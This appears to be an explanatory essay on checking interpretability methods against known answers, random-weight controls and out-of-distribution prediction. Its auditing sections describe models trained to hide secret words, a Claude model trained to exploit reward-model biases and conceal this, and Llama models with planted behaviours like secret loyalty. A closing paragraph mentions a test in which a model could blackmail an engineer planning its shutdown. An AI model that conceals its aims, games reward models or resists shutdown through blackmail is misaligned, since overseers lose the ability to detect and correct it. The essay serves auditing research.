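A wrong label can look as convincing as a right one, whether a person chose it, a language model wrote it or a program learned it as a new word. A reading therefore needs a check that doesn't depend on where its label came from. Ventris's sound values passed such a check when Blegen tried them on a tablet that Ventris had not used. Researchers who study networks can't count on a similar find, but they can test their method on a network whose answer they already know or on one that has learned nothing. They can also use a reading to predict results they haven't seen yet.

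### Networks with a known answer

Someone who sets a network's weights by hand knows what every part of it does. In 2023 DeepMind published Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. If the program counts how often each token occurs, researchers know where the activations hold the counts and can check whether an interpretation method finds them. But compiled networks are unusually tidy, because the compiler gives each variable its own place. The networks in InterpBench, a benchmark from 2024, are closer to ordinary ones. InterpBench trains each network until patching experiments on it agree with a chosen algorithm, and trains the parts that don't implement the algorithm to have no effect on the output.

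In both cases the key covers the network's internal states. Planting an algorithm this precisely in a large language model is much harder, so researchers usually plant a fact or an aim, and their key covers only that. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The word did not appear in the training data or the prompt.

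Researchers must also check that such a model has learned its word. One method, from *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), is to ask the model for a hint so obvious that anyone could guess the word, then rate from 0 to 100 how clearly the hint points to it. A high rating shows that the model has learned the word, but not which internal state holds it. Researchers can therefore use these models to test whether a method produces the right name, but not whether it finds the right units.

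### Recovering secret words

Natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in English, can sometimes name a secret word from a single model's activations. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) looked instead at what changed inside a model when it learned its secret word. The study used 20 secret words and four open models, with a separate copy of each model for each word.

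1. They gave the copy and the original model the same prompt, which had nothing to do with the secret word.
2. At a chosen token, they subtracted the original's activation from the copy's.
3. An autoencoder trained only on the original model wrote four descriptions of the difference.
4. They counted a success if at least one description contained the secret word.

The researchers recovered the word for most of the altered copies of the model. Tokens before the user's message gave the best results, so the researchers could often find the word before a copy had read a question or written anything.

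Describing a difference between activations makes sense only if adding and subtracting activations changes the descriptions in a sensible way, so the researchers tested that too. They combined the activations of three words, as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman", and looked in the resulting descriptions for the word that completes the analogy, here "queen". When they took the activations at the words themselves, 80 to 87% of descriptions included the expected word, and almost none mentioned the subtracted word.

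Some of the secrets were recovered by luck. Descriptions of Qwen models that were hiding other words still mentioned "book" 40% of the time, so finding "book" in the descriptions of the model that hid it was weak evidence. An auditor without the key would also have to pick the secret out of several paragraphs about other things.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues then trained the autoencoder further on six of the words, rewarding it for including the right one, and tested it on seven others. For Qwen, the share of descriptions that named the right word rose from 9.2% to 35.8%. For the smaller Gemma model, it rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%. The improvement on new words suggests that the Qwen autoencoder had become better at reading differences in general. But the training relied on six words with known answers, which amount to another small bilingual text.

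The method did less well when the researchers had planted a broad tendency instead of a word. The task was to work out what training had changed in three Qwen models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports. On a scale from 1 to 5, reports based on the autoencoder averaged 2.67, against 3.55 for a method designed to compare models and 1.80 for an agent that could only question the models. The descriptions usually began with the genre of the text and mentioned the advice only in passing.

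### Auditing a model with a hidden aim

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried their autoencoders on a harder case, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to have a hidden aim. Those researchers had trained it on invented documents about an Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. According to the documents, reward models gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and conceal this.

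The auditor was another Claude model, which could question the target and use tools. To succeed, it had to discover that the target's odd habits exploited known biases of reward models. Anthropic reports that auditors with a natural language autoencoder succeeded 12 to 15% of the time without access to the training data. Auditors without one succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

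In a typical success, the auditor got the target to put chocolate in a recipe, then found descriptions that referred to this as a known bias of reward models. The descriptions helped auditors connect a habit with its cause, but did not significantly increase the number of odd habits they found.

Knowing the answer beforehand helped the researchers at least in choosing which layer to read. They trained the autoencoder on a layer just before the middle of the model, where a previous study had located a feature for reward-model bias. Descriptions from autoencoders trained on a layer two thirds of the way through mentioned particular biases but not reward models. With an unfamiliar model, nobody would know which layer to read. Researchers could try several, but training an autoencoder takes a lot of compute, and they would have to decide which descriptions to believe.

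Reading activations was not always the best approach either. When auditors could search only the first stage of the training data, which contained the invented documents, they often found the Oxford study almost immediately, and the autoencoder gave them no further advantage.

### Whether success carries over

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on whether success with one planted secret predicts success with another. The researchers planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery and secret loyalty to a country, in copies of a Llama model. They used two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess it, which gave 56 models. An investigating agent examined each model and made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right.

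Tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that had learned a behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confession. The rate stayed at about 34% for models that had learned from example conversations. How easy the same behaviours were to find with these tools depended on how the researchers had planted them.

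The best tool overall used no activations. A helper model wrote the beginnings of many texts, and the target continued them outside its usual chat format. This raised the success rate across all 56 models from 35.5% to 58.0%. The gain came mostly from the models trained on documents, and it largely disappeared for those trained on conversations after the stronger training against confession.

An ordinary model, which nobody designed, differs from all of these because its concepts may have formed gradually over the whole of training, so there may be no earlier version to subtract that lacks only the concept of interest. Researchers could also put the planted secrets into words, which makes them a poor test for concepts that have no name. Success with planted secrets is therefore evidence that a method can work, but the success rate probably won't carry over to ordinary models. Failure is more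 informative, because if a method often misses a secret that researchers know is there, it would be unwise to be reassured when it finds nothing in an ordinary model.

These tests do provide an answer known independently of the experiment, because people planted it in the practice network. But researchers can't use that answer to check a reading of an ordinary network.

### Networks with nothing to find

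In 2009 neuroscientists demonstrated how easily brain scans can produce false findings. They put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal seemed to predict the emotional situations. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some places matched by chance.

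Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that research on neural networks has a similar problem. They list studies in which probes, sparse autoencoders and other methods produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The perfect patching scores that Sutter's group obtained on untrained language models belong on the same list. As a safeguard, they propose a statistical test:

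1. Apply the method to the trained network and record a score, such as a probe's accuracy.
2. Make *B* copies of the network with random weights and apply the same method to each.
3. Count how many of the copies score at least as high as the trained network.

The *p*-value is then

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

The value *p* estimates how often a random network would do as well as the trained one. If none of 20 random copies matches the trained network, *p* is 1/21, or about 4.8%, just below the usual 5% threshold. If one copy matches it, *p* is 2/21, or about 9.5%, which is not significant. We add 1 to both the number of matches and the number of copies to count the trained network as one of the candidates, so *p* is never zero.

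Méloux and colleagues tried this on BERT, using probes to predict from its activations whether a film review was positive. The probes did much better than guessing on every layer, but they didn't do significantly better on any layer than probes on 20 copies of BERT with random weights. Random weights scramble a review without necessarily removing the information about which words it contains, so a probe can still learn to associate some patterns with praise.

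Probes for parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, passed only in the middle layers. Another experiment probed a small Pythia model for the locations of places. The random copies in this experiment had randomised later weights but kept the embeddings, which already contain some information about location. The last layers of the trained model still did better than the copies, so the model had added information beyond what was in the embeddings. The choice of which weights to randomise therefore determines what the test can show.

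The test on parts of speech has the same weakness as the analysis of the salmon. Testing all 12 of BERT's layers creates 12 opportunities for a chance success. The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by 12, which gives about 0.4%. A p-value that low requires at least 239 random copies, and Méloux and colleagues used 20. The finding is still plausible, because earlier studies also found that the middle layers were best for parts of speech.

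Even with enough copies, Méloux and colleagues call this test "a very low bar". A finding that passes must depend on something the network learned, but its label may still be wrong. The first study of the Othello network would have passed comfortably, even though it used the labels "black" and "white" when the network was tracking "mine" and "yours".

A stricter comparison uses networks that differ from the target only in the respect under study. Blasi Núñez and colleagues made this comparison by checking how often "book" appeared in the descriptions of models with other hidden words. Those models had received the same kind of training, so the comparison tested whether the descriptions reflected the particular word, not just whether the model had learned something.

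Controls of this kind don't need a key to the trained network. Researchers know that the random weights contain no learned concepts because they generated those weights themselves. But the test can only reject readings. People still have to propose them, and in these experiments they also supplied the labels for praise, parts of speech and places.

### Predicting new cases

If two readings both beat a random network, that comparison doesn't help to choose between them. Researchers can sometimes separate them by fixing each reading first and then testing it on cases not used to find it. Méloux and colleagues want this test to be part of a stricter routine, in which researchers would specify which questions an explanation must answer, which kinds of explanation they will consider and how they will measure errors. Researchers would then report how uncertain the result is, for example by listing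 all the explanations the evidence still allows.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested readings in this way on a small Llama model. One task, as in the experiments on Pythia, was to name the person who receives a gift. The algorithm again had an inner variable for whether the giver's name came first or second. The model gave the right name for 98% of ordinary sentences but only 83% of sentences with names from another language. Huang and colleagues wanted to predict which of the latter it would get right.

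1. They used patching on ordinary sentences to find where the variable sits in the activations.
2. They ran the model on a new sentence and saved the value of the variable.
3. They patched this value into runs on several ordinary sentences that the model had answered correctly.
4. They checked how often the patched runs gave the name that the algorithm predicted. The more often they did, the more likely the model was to have answered the new sentence correctly.

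Geiger and colleagues explain that this should work because a model tends to get a new case right when it has matched the case to a procedure it already uses. If so, the variable should have the right value, and patching that value into a familiar sentence should have its usual effect.

Huang and colleagues compared this method with two others. One was the model's confidence, the probability it gave to the tokens of its answer. The other was a probe trained to predict, from the activation at the last token of the prompt, whether the answer would be right. The scores below are the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the price task, the model judges whether a price lies between two others.

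| Method | Ordinary prices | Changed currency format | Ordinary names | Names from another language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching the variable | 0.907 | 0.856 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| Probe | 0.955 | 0.627 | 0.822 | 0.607 |
| Confidence | 0.793 | 0.631 | 0.935 | 0.767 |

The probe was the best of these methods on ordinary prices, but it was not much better than guessing when the currency format changed. It had presumably learned a sign of a right answer that was reliable only for the original prompts. Patching lost much less of its accuracy, and it did best on 8 of the 10 altered tests that Huang and colleagues ran across five tasks. On average, it improved on the existing methods by 13.84%.

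Patching was less useful where researchers knew little about how the model solved the task. On ordinary questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, patching scored 0.785, slightly below the 0.810 scored by the model's confidence. Questions about international law and abstract algebra share little except their format, so the algorithm could describe only a small part of what the model does.

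Prediction can also distinguish between readings that patching alone cannot. Huang and colleagues found places in the early layers where patching had almost exactly the effects the algorithm predicted, but the variable was a poor guide to whether the model would answer correctly. They suspect the model easily computes what it needs there even when it goes on to make a mistake. They suggest that if two locations for a variable have similar interchange-intervention accuracy, the one that better predicts the model's behaviour is preferable.

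For this test, Huang and colleagues needed the right answers to the tasks, such as whether a price lies between two others, but no key to the internal states. A test of structure alone does not even need the right answers. Researchers can write down what the algorithm predicts after a patch that nobody has tried, then run the patch and compare the result with the prediction. This kind of check needs only further experiments, although people supplied the algorithms and decided which changes left a task essentially the same.

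Names are harder to check this way. In the unlabelled circuit that compares two pairs, opposite readings of B2 predict the same signals in every new run. A name in ordinary language can be easier to check because it connects the feature to facts outside the circuit. A feature labelled "Texas" should be active on a text about Houston even if the text never mentions the state, but only someone who knows that Houston is in Texas can make that prediction.

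Even when nobody can observe the right answer, researchers may be able to predict the direction of a change. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues altered how likely Claude Opus 4.6 was to suspect it was being tested, and the share of conversations whose descriptions mentioned a test moved in the expected direction. Descriptions also suggested a test in 2 of 50 ordinary coding conversations, which gives a rough idea of how often false alarms occur. Both of those conversations were about designing tests.

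In one of their experiments, the model's own text also provided a partial key. The model was in a simulated workplace where it had the chance to blackmail an engineer who planned to shut it down, and it sometimes wrote that it suspected a test. The descriptions indicated such suspicion less often than the model's text did. This may be partly because the researchers read activations at only 50 random tokens in replies thousands of tokens long. But the descriptions at tokens right beside the model's statements of suspicion didn't mention a test either. The researchers therefore recommend using the measure to compare situations, not to estimate how strongly the model believes it is being tested.
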